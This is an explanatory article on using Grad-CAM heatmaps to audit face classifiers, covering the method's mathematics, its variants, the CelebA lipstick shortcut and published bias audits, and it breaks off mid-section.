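# Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence of what face classifiers rely on

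## What is a face classifier, and what does an audit of one ask?

A face classifier is a neural network that takes an image of a face and gives it a label or a score. The label may be a gender, an age group or an expression, or it may mark the photograph as real or fake. Its builders usually know how often the classifier is right, but they often don't know which parts of the face or the surrounding picture led to its answer. An audit tries to find out. One of the most common tools for this is Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap (also called a saliency map) over the face. The bright areas count most towards the network's output. How much an auditor can conclude from a heatmap depends on how the network gets from image to label and on what the auditor wants to claim.

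### From image to label

Grad-CAM audits mostly deal with convolutional neural networks. These networks take in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small patch of learned weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel, which records how strongly that filter responds at each place in the image.

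The next layer does the same to the feature maps instead of the pixels, so its detectors respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The maps also shrink in later layers. ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and ends with 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, though its value depends on a much larger area of the image.

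ResNet-18 computes a class score, or logit, by averaging each of the 512 maps into a single number, multiplying each average by a learned weight and adding the results. For a yes-or-no label, the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. The label is "yes" if the probability passes a threshold, usually 0.5. A classifier with several classes computes one score for each and picks the highest.

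Training sets all the weights using gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises the network's error by 0.03, the gradient of the error with respect to that weight is 3, and the training procedure lowers the weight a little. It repeats this for millions of weights over many batches of images. Grad-CAM instead takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps and uses it to set how much each map counts in the heatmap. Because a gradient describes only small changes, it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as wiping the lipstick off a face.

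Fine-tuning is further training of a network already trained on other data or for another purpose. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, first trained a network to distinguish about eight thousand people, then fine-tuned it to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat". Without the first stage, average accuracy on their main dataset dropped from 87% to 83%. Fine-tuning can change every layer or only some of them. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, took a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of everyday objects and retrained only its last layer to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, so the feature maps for any given image stayed the same and only the weights that combine them into a score changed.

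### CelebA and the lipstick shortcut

Much of this research uses CelebA, a dataset that Liu and colleagues built from about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities. A labelling company marked each image with five key points and 40 yes-or-no attributes, among them "male", "young", "eyeglasses", "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick". The "male" label records how someone classified a person from a photograph. Park and He point out that it is not evidence of that person's sex or gender identity, and that the documentation contains little about how the annotators resolved ambiguous cases. "Female" below means only that the "male" label is absent.

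The attributes in celebrity photographs reflect the conventions of those photographs. Across CelebA's 202,599 images, Park and He found a correlation of −0.789 between "wearing lipstick" and "male", where −1 would mean that every face has exactly one of the two attributes. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that 99% of lipstick-wearing faces are labeled "female".

A network could therefore do well by relying on lipstick alone. Its rule would be to answer "female" if the face wears lipstick and "male" otherwise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a vision network's internal representations, lists 95,715 images with lipstick and 84,434 with the "male" label. Combined with the 99% share, these counts imply that the lipstick rule would be right on about 88% of CelebA, including nearly all the men and about 80% of the women. Almost all of its errors,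 about 23,000, would be on women without lipstick.

Lipstick here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions rather than their appearance. The paper also describes a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach.

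### What accuracy leaves open

A classifier can solve the star-and-moon task by at least three rules: it can use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules score well on test images that resemble the training images, so we can't tell from the score which one the classifier uses. The same problem arises in ordinary practice, where researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, stress that the test part then often contains the same misleading correlations as the training part. Accuracy stays high until the classifier is tested on images from another source.

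The network of Liu and colleagues predicted the "male" label correctly on 98% of CelebA test images. It cannot have used lipstick alone, given the arithmetic above. But a network might reach 98% by using lipstick wherever it could and other cues for the remaining faces, or without using lipstick at all.

Breaking accuracy down by group helps with the separate question of which groups a classifier gets wrong most often. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial gender classifiers on a new set of faces balanced by skin type. Two existing benchmarks were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a system could fail on darker faces and still have a good average. On the new set, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The results did not show what in the images caused the errors, though skin colour was the obvious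 candidate.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested whether skin tone caused the errors of IBM's commercial classifier, using a close copy of the same dataset. They lightened only the skin in photographs of 212 darker-skinned women. Most scores barely changed, and only 5 or 9 of the women, depending on the lightening method, went from being misclassified to being classified correctly. Hair length was another possible cause, since 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, but classifiers trained on faces cropped to exclude the hair showed the same gap between groups. A third technique searched for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the label. For "female", it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up.

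The hair result is weaker than the skin result. IBM's system did not accept such tight crops, so the researchers trained other classifiers for that experiment, and a gap in those classifiers does not rule out that IBM's system used hair. They searched for sufficient features on yet another network. Still, the study shows that a table of error rates can fall well short of explaining the errors. The groups in the table differed by skin type, but skin tone on its own had very little effect.

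Each of these tests also required someone to suspect that skin tone or hair mattered, then label or edit photographs to check. Heatmaps appealed to auditors partly because they need no such guess and no extra labels. Grad-CAM takes the network and an image and produces a map in one pass, and the bright area may fall on something nobody had thought to check. Delzer and Bender describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, a feature that auditors would be unlikely to include as a category in an error table.

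### Location, reliance and reasoning

Suppose a gender classifier labels a photograph of a woman in red lipstick "female", and the Grad-CAM heatmap is brightest over her mouth. An auditor might write that the classifier "focuses on the mouth". That phrase can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

A **location claim** is a claim about where the heatmap is bright, such as at the mouth. To check it, the auditor needs the heatmap and an outline of the mouth. In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) do this systematically by averaging the heatmap's brightness inside each of 19 regions of the face over a whole set of test images. Averaging matters because one heatmap supports a location claim about only one photograph. They trained a gender classifier on data in which lipstick and gender matched 99% of the time, and in six sample heatmaps from it, the brightness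 at the mouth was inconsistent from face to face.

A **reliance claim** is a claim about the classifier, for example that its output would be different if the mouth were different. Measuring the heatmap can't settle this directly, so the auditor has to change the picture, run the classifier again and compare the scores. The auditor can cover the mouth to test reliance on a region, or remove the lipstick and leave the lips to test reliance on a property. The second test needs a counterfactual image, a version of the photograph that differs in one respect and otherwise stays as constant as possible. The two tests can give different results, since covering the mouth might lower the score by hiding a smile, while removing the lipstick has no effect.

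*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes tests of this kind on a gender classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender. On one face, adding make-up barely changed the decision, and when the experimenters also shortened the hair, the hair had the larger effect. On another face, adding make-up moved the decision towards "male", but the edit also brightened the lighting, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A few faces can only suggest what a classifier relies on, but these are enough to show that make-up need not matter much to a given network, even though the correlations in CelebA might lead one to expect it to.

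A **reasoning claim** describes the process behind the classifier's output, for example that it detects lipstick and infers from it that the face is a woman's. If the auditor removes the lipstick and the score for "female" drops from 3 to −1, that is good evidence that the classifier relies on lipstick in this photograph, but it doesn't establish how. The network might contain something like a lipstick detector. It might instead respond to contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin, which lipstick increases but which also varies among faces without make-up. It might add up make-up over the whole face, including the lips, or it might count lipstick only when there is no beard. Other edits, such as darkening bare lips or putting lipstick on a bearded man, would have different results depending on which account is right. To tell the accounts apart, the auditor needs to make a series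 of such edits or measure what the network's internal channels respond to, and preferably do both.

The first claim requires a single heatmap, the second requires a second image with its own score, and the third requires a set of experiments designed to separate rival explanations. But the claims do not strictly build on one another. An auditor can test reliance without drawing a heatmap, and a classifier may rely on a region that the heatmap leaves dark. Published audits vary in how carefully they separate the claims. Park and He state that their heatmaps do not identify which properties within a region the network used, and Sarridis and colleagues distinguish the "where" of a model's focus from the "what".

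### Why faces are a special case

Researchers first developed most heatmap methods for photographs of objects, which can appear anywhere in the frame. Face images are far more uniform. CelebA comes as raw photographs and also in an aligned version, which *Facial Attributes* (2018) notes was made using facial landmarks that people marked by hand. The eyes and mouth are therefore in nearly the same place in every aligned picture, so an auditor can average hundreds of heatmaps and still know where the nose is. This uniformity also makes it harder to notice when a heatmap method fails. *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, by John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, applied Grad-CAM to three networks trained on different face tasks and found that it generally marked the centre of the face in all of them. A blob in the middle of the image would look wrong if the photograph showed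 a dog at the left edge, but on an aligned face it falls on the nose and upper lip, where it is easy to read as a finding.

Facial features are also small and close together. With a 7-by-7 grid over the whole image, a mouth may span only a cell or two, and the same cells can cover the teeth, a moustache or part of the chin. A heatmap that coarse can separate the forehead from the jaw, but it separates the lips from the skin around them much less reliably.

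Many attributes besides lipstick and gender vary together. Park and He report that in CelebA the correlation between lipstick and heavy make-up is 0.802, and between smiling and high cheekbones 0.683. Some of these correlations come from fashion and others from anatomy, since a smile lifts the cheeks as it widens the mouth. John and colleagues add that hair colour depends on age and that men's and women's smiles may differ in structure. Some labels also don't correspond to a single part of the face. When Liu and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered for each attribute, those for "bags under eyes" were local, but those for "male", "young" and "attractive" were spread widely.

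In the cow example, the shortcut and the animal are in different parts of the picture, so a heatmap that is bright on the grass is at least a strong hint that the classifier relies on the shortcut. But lipstick sits on the lips, and the shape of the lips may be a cue that the auditor would accept, so a heatmap that is bright on the mouth could reflect reliance on either.

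## How does Grad-CAM turn a prediction into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an older, simpler method that works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure. On a network like ResNet-18, the two methods produce the same heatmap.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed CAM for networks that, like ResNet-18, get each class score from a weighted sum of the averages of their last feature maps. The averaging step is called global average pooling. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving aside the constant that many networks add at the end, the class score $y^c$ is

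$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Both expressions add up the same products in a different order. On the left, the network averages each map over the whole image and then applies the weight. On the right, the weighting comes first, which gives each cell its own total, and the score is the mean of these totals. The grid of cell totals, $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, is the CAM heatmap. It involves no approximation, but it covers only the last step of the computation, so it does not show what in the photograph produced the feature maps.

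Many networks don't end this way. VGG, an older design, passes its last feature maps through several layers that mix all positions together, so no single weight links a map to a class. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and one layer of weights, then retrained the network. Its error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The bigger problem for an auditor is that the retrained network is no longer the one under audit.

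### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the restriction by using gradients where CAM uses the network's final weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. The auditor picks an image, a class and a convolutional layer. The software runs the image through the network and stores the layer's feature maps.
2. The software works backwards from the class score to find its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients over each map, so that each channel gets one weight:

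$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero. The function that does the replacing is called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

4. It enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cells, with closer cells counting for more.
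5. It divides everything by the largest value, so that the brightest point is 1, then applies a colour palette and lays the result over the face.

All this takes one forward run of the network and part of a backward one, with no retraining.

### A toy face

Suppose a tiny gender classifier ends in a grid of 2 by 2 cells, with the eyes in the top row and the mouth in the bottom row. It has an eye channel and a mouth channel, and for one photograph their feature maps are

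$$A^{\text{eye}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{\text{mouth}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "female" is 2 times the mean of the eye channel plus 1 times the mean of the mouth channel. The means are 1.5 and 1, so the score is 4.

If any one cell of the eye channel rises by 1, the channel's mean rises by 0.25 and the score by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 in all four cells, and so is its average. For the mouth channel it is 0.25. The weighted sum is

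$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four values add up to 4, the class score, so here the map divides the score among the cells. CAM would use the weights 2 and 1 directly and give a map four times as large, with 8 and 4 on top and 3 and 1 below. After division by the maximum, both methods give 1 and 0.5 for the eyes and 0.375 and 0.125 for the mouth. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same normalized map on any network with CAM's architecture. If more layers lie between the chosen feature maps and the score, the map may not add up to the score.

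Enlarging the grid can also brighten areas where no channel responded. The middle of the toy face, where the nose would be, is equally far from all four cells, so it gets their average, 0.5. That is brighter than the left mouth cell, although neither channel detects noses. A finer grid reduces the effect, but the smooth blobs on a real heatmap still look more detailed than the 49 numbers they are computed from.

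### What happens to evidence against the label

The toy network could also have a beard channel, with a value of 2 in both mouth cells and 0 in the eye cells, that lowers the score for "female" by 2 times its mean. The mean is 1, so the score drops from 4 to 2. The channel's gradient is −0.5, so it subtracts 1 from each mouth cell of the heatmap. The bottom row becomes −0.25 and −0.75, and ReLU turns both into zero. The mouth channel still adds 1 to the score and the beard channel subtracts 2, but the mouth area looks as dark as a blank wall would. So a dark region can contain no evidence, or it can contain strong evidence for the label and stronger evidence against it.

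Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU to remove negative values because they wanted to show only what supports the chosen class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this step by drawing a box around the bright region and comparing it with the object's true position. Without ReLU, the error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But this test only measures how well the heatmap locates objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, evidence against "cat" mostly lies on the dog, so removing it leaves a cleaner outline of the cat. On a face, evidence for and against a label can fall in the same few cells, so removing negative values can erase information an auditor would want.

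A partial remedy from the same paper is to reverse the sign of the gradients and draw a second map of what lowers the score. For the bearded toy face, the second map has 0.25 and 0.75 in the mouth cells and nothing at the eyes. Even with both maps, the auditor sees only the net value in each cell, not the positive and negative amounts that produced it.

### Which class, and which version of the score

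Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, including ones the network didn't choose. When a classifier labels a woman "male", an auditor can map the evidence for either "male" or "female". Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, recommends using the predicted class, arguing that auditors often have only the prediction and that errors need explaining too. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the heatmap for "hammerhead" was bright only on the tail. If a classifier has a single output and a high score means "male", Grad-CAM applied to that score shows the evidence for "male" even when the network labels the photograph "female", unless the auditor reverses the sign.

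Grad-CAM also produces a heatmap for a class that the network considers very unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the heatmaps for the dog and cat classes still marked the right animals. They took this as a sign of robustness. It also means that a well-placed heatmap is no evidence that the network assigned the class a substantial probability.

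A network with several outputs usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p^c = e^{y^c}/\sum_k e^{y^k}$. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the score before softmax, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, report finding software that uses the probability. The choice can move the bright area from one part of the face to another. Go back to the toy face without a beard and add an output for "male", equal to 2 times the mean of the eye channel, which comes to 3. The probability of "female" is then about 0.73. Cai derives a general formula for the map based on the probability. For two classes, and before ReLU, it comes to

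$$L^{\text{prob}} = p(1-p)\left(L^{\text{female}} - L^{\text{male}}\right)$$

The eye values are the same in both maps, so they cancel, leaving only the mouth. An auditor would therefore report that the classifier focuses on the eyes if they used the score, but on the mouth if they used the probability. The probability better explains why the classifier predicted "female" rather than "male", because the eye channel raises both scores equally and can't affect which is higher.

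Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same quantity to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but changes the gradients of the scores if that quantity depends on the image. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that give the same probabilities for an image and slight variations of it, but very different Grad-CAM maps for that image.

They still suggest using the score for Grad-CAM because the map based on the probability fades out as $p$ approaches 1 and the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero. Cai shows this with a photograph of an axolotl to which ResNet-18 gave a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1. The map based on the probability failed to mark the animal, while the map based on the score marked it. Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids both problems, because whatever is common to the classes cancels and the result isn't multiplied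 by $p(1-p)$. Finer-CAM, a recent variant, uses this kind of difference between a class and a similar one, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026). For a classifier with a single output, the choice between score and probability hardly matters, because $p(1-p)$ is the same for every cell and scaling the map removes it.

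### Layer, grid and colour

Auditors nearly always choose the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues tried every depth of VGG-16 and found that the maps located objects less and less well in earlier layers. This is partly because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight. An early channel might detect horizontal edges all over the image, including one between the lips that may matter to the prediction and one on a wall that doesn't. Both edges get the same weight, so both appear in the heatmap.

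The drawback of a late layer is its coarse grid. On ResNet-18's 7 by 7 grid, an eye and its eyebrow may share one 32-pixel cell. VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid with 16-pixel cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues still blame low resolution for a map that missed a thin bicycle. Maps could miss spectacle frames and eyebrows for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from the GoogLeNet network to raise its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The modified network was better at locating objects but worse at naming them, with an error of 35.0% instead of 31.9%.

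Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME* by changing a photograph in small steps to push the values in one cell towards zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In a shallower face recognition network, the changed pixels lay roughly under the cell, but in deeper networks, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face. If this is common, a bright patch at the hairline may be caused by the nose. The evidence on faces consists of example pictures, so it shows that the mismatch occurs but not how often.

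Scaling removes information about how strong the evidence was. A face with a score of 4 and one with a score of 0.4 can have identical heatmaps, because dividing by the maximum makes the brightest point 1 in both. The same happens when comparing heatmaps from two models. Some software also subtracts the minimum, and *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) describes a version that does this. On the toy face, subtracting the minimum would change the right mouth cell from 0.125 to 0, even though that cell contributed to the score.

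Colour also affects how readers interpret a heatmap. On the common blue-to-red palette, the toy's left mouth cell, at 0.375, appears light blue. A reader could easily mistake it for background, but it supplied 0.75 of the score of 4, nearly a fifth. The colours also have no fixed meaning. In the opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, supporting evidence is red in the Grad-CAM maps but blue in the occlusion maps beside them, which are made by covering parts of the image and measuring the change in the score.

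### The main variants

Most variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how they set the weights.

**Grad-CAM++** is meant to keep small features from fading. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) motivate it with an invented example in which three channels detect parts of an object that cover 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. They assume a gradient of 1 wherever a part appears and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradients then gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the map. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which in the example makes all three parts equally bright. The example doesn't describe the last layer of a ResNet-18, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, as on the toy face, whatever area the channel responds to.

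Lerma and Lucas computed the Grad-CAM++ weighting factors for 10,000 images and found that they cluster around one half. Scaling the heatmap cancels a constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. On the bearded toy face, leaving out those gradients removes the beard channel and makes the mouth light up again, as if there were no beard. Lerma and Lucas also found software labelled simply "Grad-CAM" that leaves out the negative gradients, so two audits that both report using Grad-CAM may have used different methods.

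**LayerCAM** weights each cell separately. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies the value in each cell by the gradient in that cell, and adds up the channels. (HiResCAM also works cell by cell but keeps the negative gradients.) An edge detector can therefore contribute to the heatmap at the mouth but not on the wall. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) explains that this is why LayerCAM can use early layers with fine grids, while most CAM methods can't. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combine maps from several layers, using late ones for rough position and early ones for detail. For the toy face without a beard, LayerCAM gives the same result as Grad-CAM because the gradients are constant within each channel and none are negative.

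**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each channel's feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it. In the toy example, the eye channel would leave the left eye fully visible, show the right eye at half brightness, and black out the mouth. Score-CAM then runs the network on the masked photograph and bases the channel's weight on the resulting score. In one of the paper's examples, which compares three channels, the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when only its region remained visible.

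In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the half of the pixels that each heatmap marked as most important lowered the network's confidence by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, which also sets its weights by masking photographs. A face reduced to a pair of eyes on black is also unlike anything in a normal training set, so its score may not reflect how much the eyes matter in a whole face. Score-CAM is slow because it needs a separate run for every channel, or 512 runs per photograph for the last layer of ResNet-18. Cai reports that, on a larger network, Score-CAM took over 32 hours to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

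The gradient-based variants differ much less from one another at the last layer. In Cai's tests on ResNet-18, confidence fell by an average of 18.7% for Grad-CAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM++, compared with 71.2% for maps with random channel weights. The tests used photographs of objects, and the variants could differ more on faces if negative evidence matters more there.

### Ages, pairs of faces and transformers

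Grad-CAM needs only a number that depends smoothly on the feature maps, so it also works for regression, such as estimating age in years. Bright areas then mark what raises the estimate. Suppose an age estimator adds a constant 35 to its weighted channel means and estimates that a face is 31. Before ReLU, the cells of the map add up to −4. ReLU deletes the negative cells, so the heatmap shows only the places that pushed the estimate up from 35. To see why the estimate was low, the auditor has to reverse the map's sign before applying ReLU. An age heatmap is hard to interpret unless its caption says whether bright areas raise or lower the estimate.

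In face verification, the network decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the two lists are. There is no class score, so the adapted method takes the gradient of the similarity. Zhang and Günther describe a version that uses the dot product of the embeddings (multiply matching entries and add the results) and follows its gradient back to the feature maps of each photograph, which gives two heatmaps. When one photograph is held fixed, its embedding serves the same role as the class weights in a classifier. The heatmap for a face therefore depends on the face it is compared with, and changing that second face can move the bright area. These networks also tend to flatten their last feature maps into one long list instead of averaging them. Each position then has its own weights, so the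 gradients differ between positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards those differences.

Grad-CAM is a less natural fit for vision transformers. These models cut the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Self-attention layers then let every token draw on all the others. To apply Grad-CAM, the software arranges the tokens back into a grid and treats each entry in the token lists as a channel. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolution is designed to combine nearby information, while attention carries information over long distances. By the last layer, the token for the mouth patch may hold much information from elsewhere in the image. Many transformers also base the label on one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these models, the patch tokens that come out of the final layer don't affect the score, so their gradients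 are zero and the auditor has to use an earlier layer.

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely heatmaps for a standard vision transformer correlated with the effect of image regions on its output, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Grad-CAM scored between 0 and 0.03 across five sets of photographs, none of them of faces. The paper's proposed method did better, but scored at most 0.16. Because every method scored so low, the measure itself may be partly at fault, and the study included no convolutional network for comparison. Still, the result gives an auditor little reason to trust a Grad-CAM map of a transformer as much as one of a ResNet.

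## What have Grad-CAM audits of face classifiers reported?

Most Grad-CAM audits of face classifiers report heatmaps that are bright on the eyes, nose or mouth. Some papers show heatmaps for a few photographs. Others average the heatmaps of thousands of aligned faces, so that a few unusual pictures have little effect on the result. The most thorough papers outline the parts of each face and compute a brightness score for each part, which other researchers can compare with their own. These scores measure only the heatmap, and few of the papers test whether the classifier relies on a region by changing it and running the classifier again.

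### Single photographs

In the simplest audits, researchers pick some test photographs, make a heatmap for each and describe where the red falls. Pham, Vu and Tran (2021), in *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network*, did this for a network that sorts faces into six emotions and a neutral state. The network was right on 74% of the test images in FER2013, a collection of about 36,000 small grey photographs. The red areas were often near the mouth or the eyes, and Pham, Vu and Tran conclude that the network bases its decisions on these areas. But the heatmaps only support a claim about where the red fell on the faces shown. Covering the mouth or the eyes would have tested whether the network relied on them.

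The paper's introduction already states that expressions show mainly in the eyes and mouth, while hair and jawline contribute little. Heatmaps that confirm an expectation are easy to accept without a test. The paper's heatmaps are also coarse, because the network ends in a 7 by 7 grid. FER2013 photographs are 48 pixels wide, so each cell is about seven original pixels wide.

*MMME* (2025), which presents a dataset of micro-expressions (brief, faint facial movements), interprets heatmaps in more anatomical detail. It uses one photograph for each of seven emotions and matches the bright areas to muscles. For happiness, it reports that the heatmap highlights the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corner of the lips. But this muscle runs under the skin from the cheekbone to the mouth, so a bright patch there could equally reflect the cheek, the lip corner or the fold between them. With one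 photograph per emotion, readers also can't tell whether another happy face would give the same result, or whether heatmaps of sad faces would highlight the same area.

In *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection*, Korchi and Waga (2026) trained two deepfake detectors on 100,000 images, half real faces and half generated by StyleGAN. A small network trained from scratch classified 84% of the validation images correctly, and a larger one pretrained on everyday photographs classified 96% correctly. On one example face, the small network's heatmap was concentrated near the eyes, while the pretrained network's covered more of the upper face.

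Korchi and Waga claim only that the maps show which regions are highlighted, and warn that the maps are not causal explanations. They add that a detector might exploit subtle differences between the collection of real photographs and the generator's output. Such differences could be spread over the whole image, and a heatmap would then be a poor way to find them.

### Averages over many faces

When faces are aligned, researchers can average the heatmaps cell by cell. The result doesn't depend on which examples they chose to print, but it hides variation between faces. An average that is bright at both the eyes and the mouth could come from heatmaps that are each bright at both, or from some that are bright only at the eyes and others only at the mouth.

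Bárdos-Deák, Király and Kerepesi (2026), in *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, averaged heatmaps for networks that estimate age from the mugshots of Illinois prisoners. The front-view network was off by 3.1 years on average and the side-view network by 3.7. They concluded from the averaged maps that the mouth, nose and eyes are the most important areas. They gave no scores for these regions and did not test the networks with any of them covered.

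They also averaged the heatmaps over all layers of the network, which makes the result harder to interpret. Early layers respond to edges anywhere in the image, and the eyes, nose and mouth contain many of the strongest edges in a face, so those features could appear bright regardless of what the network had learned about age. The software had also cropped every photograph to the face, which puts the same features near the middle, where John and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps tend to be bright for quite different face tasks.

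When a network received the front and side views together, the heatmaps were much brighter on the front view. The researchers also combined the estimates of two separate networks, one for each view, and the best-fitting formula multiplied the front estimate by 0.75 and the side estimate by 0.30. This gives the heatmap finding some independent support, although the formula describes a different system.

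### The central strip in DeepFace

*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARFACE, a dataset of photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers in eight countries, and used it to audit five gender classifiers. One of them, the open-source program DeepFace, labelled more than 99.9% of the men correctly. It correctly labelled 76% of the women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but only 26% of the women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies.

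To find out why, the researchers made Grad-CAM maps. They published twelve examples, along with average maps for correctly and incorrectly labelled men and women. When DeepFace labelled a face male, the heatmap showed a narrow vertical strip from the forehead to the mouth, brightest at the nose. When it labelled a face female, the bright areas varied from face to face, and the researchers call them random. The pattern matched the label rather than the person's gender, since women mislabelled as male also had the strip.

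The averages reasonably support this claim about location for the "male" answers, which include about 400 misclassified women. The evidence on misclassified men is much weaker. DeepFace was 99.91% accurate on 5,648 men, so the average for men it classified as female is based on only about five of them.

The contrast between strip and scatter is less clear as evidence about the classifier. Grad-CAM maps usually explain the predicted class. If these do too, the maps for faces that DeepFace called male and female use different channel weights, so the two sets should differ somewhat. Drawing both a "male" and a "female" map for every face would help. If the "male" map showed the strip even on faces that DeepFace called female, the strip would reflect the "male" score rather than how the network handles a particular group of people.

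The scatter could also come from scaling. If DeepFace outputs "female" mainly when evidence for "male" is missing, the "female" map would contain only small positive values, and dividing them by the largest would make them look as bright as strong evidence. Comparing the maps before scaling would show whether this happened.

Jaiswal and colleagues take the maps as support for their finding that such systems are better equipped to classify men, and note that DeepFace's training data contained mostly male faces. They also describe the maps as the basis for their remedy, which was to fine-tune DeepFace on as few as 16 or 32 whole photographs, balanced by gender and country. But that procedure doesn't use the location of the strip, and the table of error rates would have been reason enough to try it. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps more directly when they rebalanced the training photographs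 of a doctor-versus-nurse classifier whose maps were bright on faces and hair.

### Accurate answers with blank heatmaps

In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) found that an orderly heatmap can be a sign that a classifier has learned its task poorly. They studied a ResNet-50 that predicts all 40 CelebA attributes at once, with a separate score for each that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". They reversed the sign of the gradients whenever the answer was "no", so that each map showed support for the answer the network gave.

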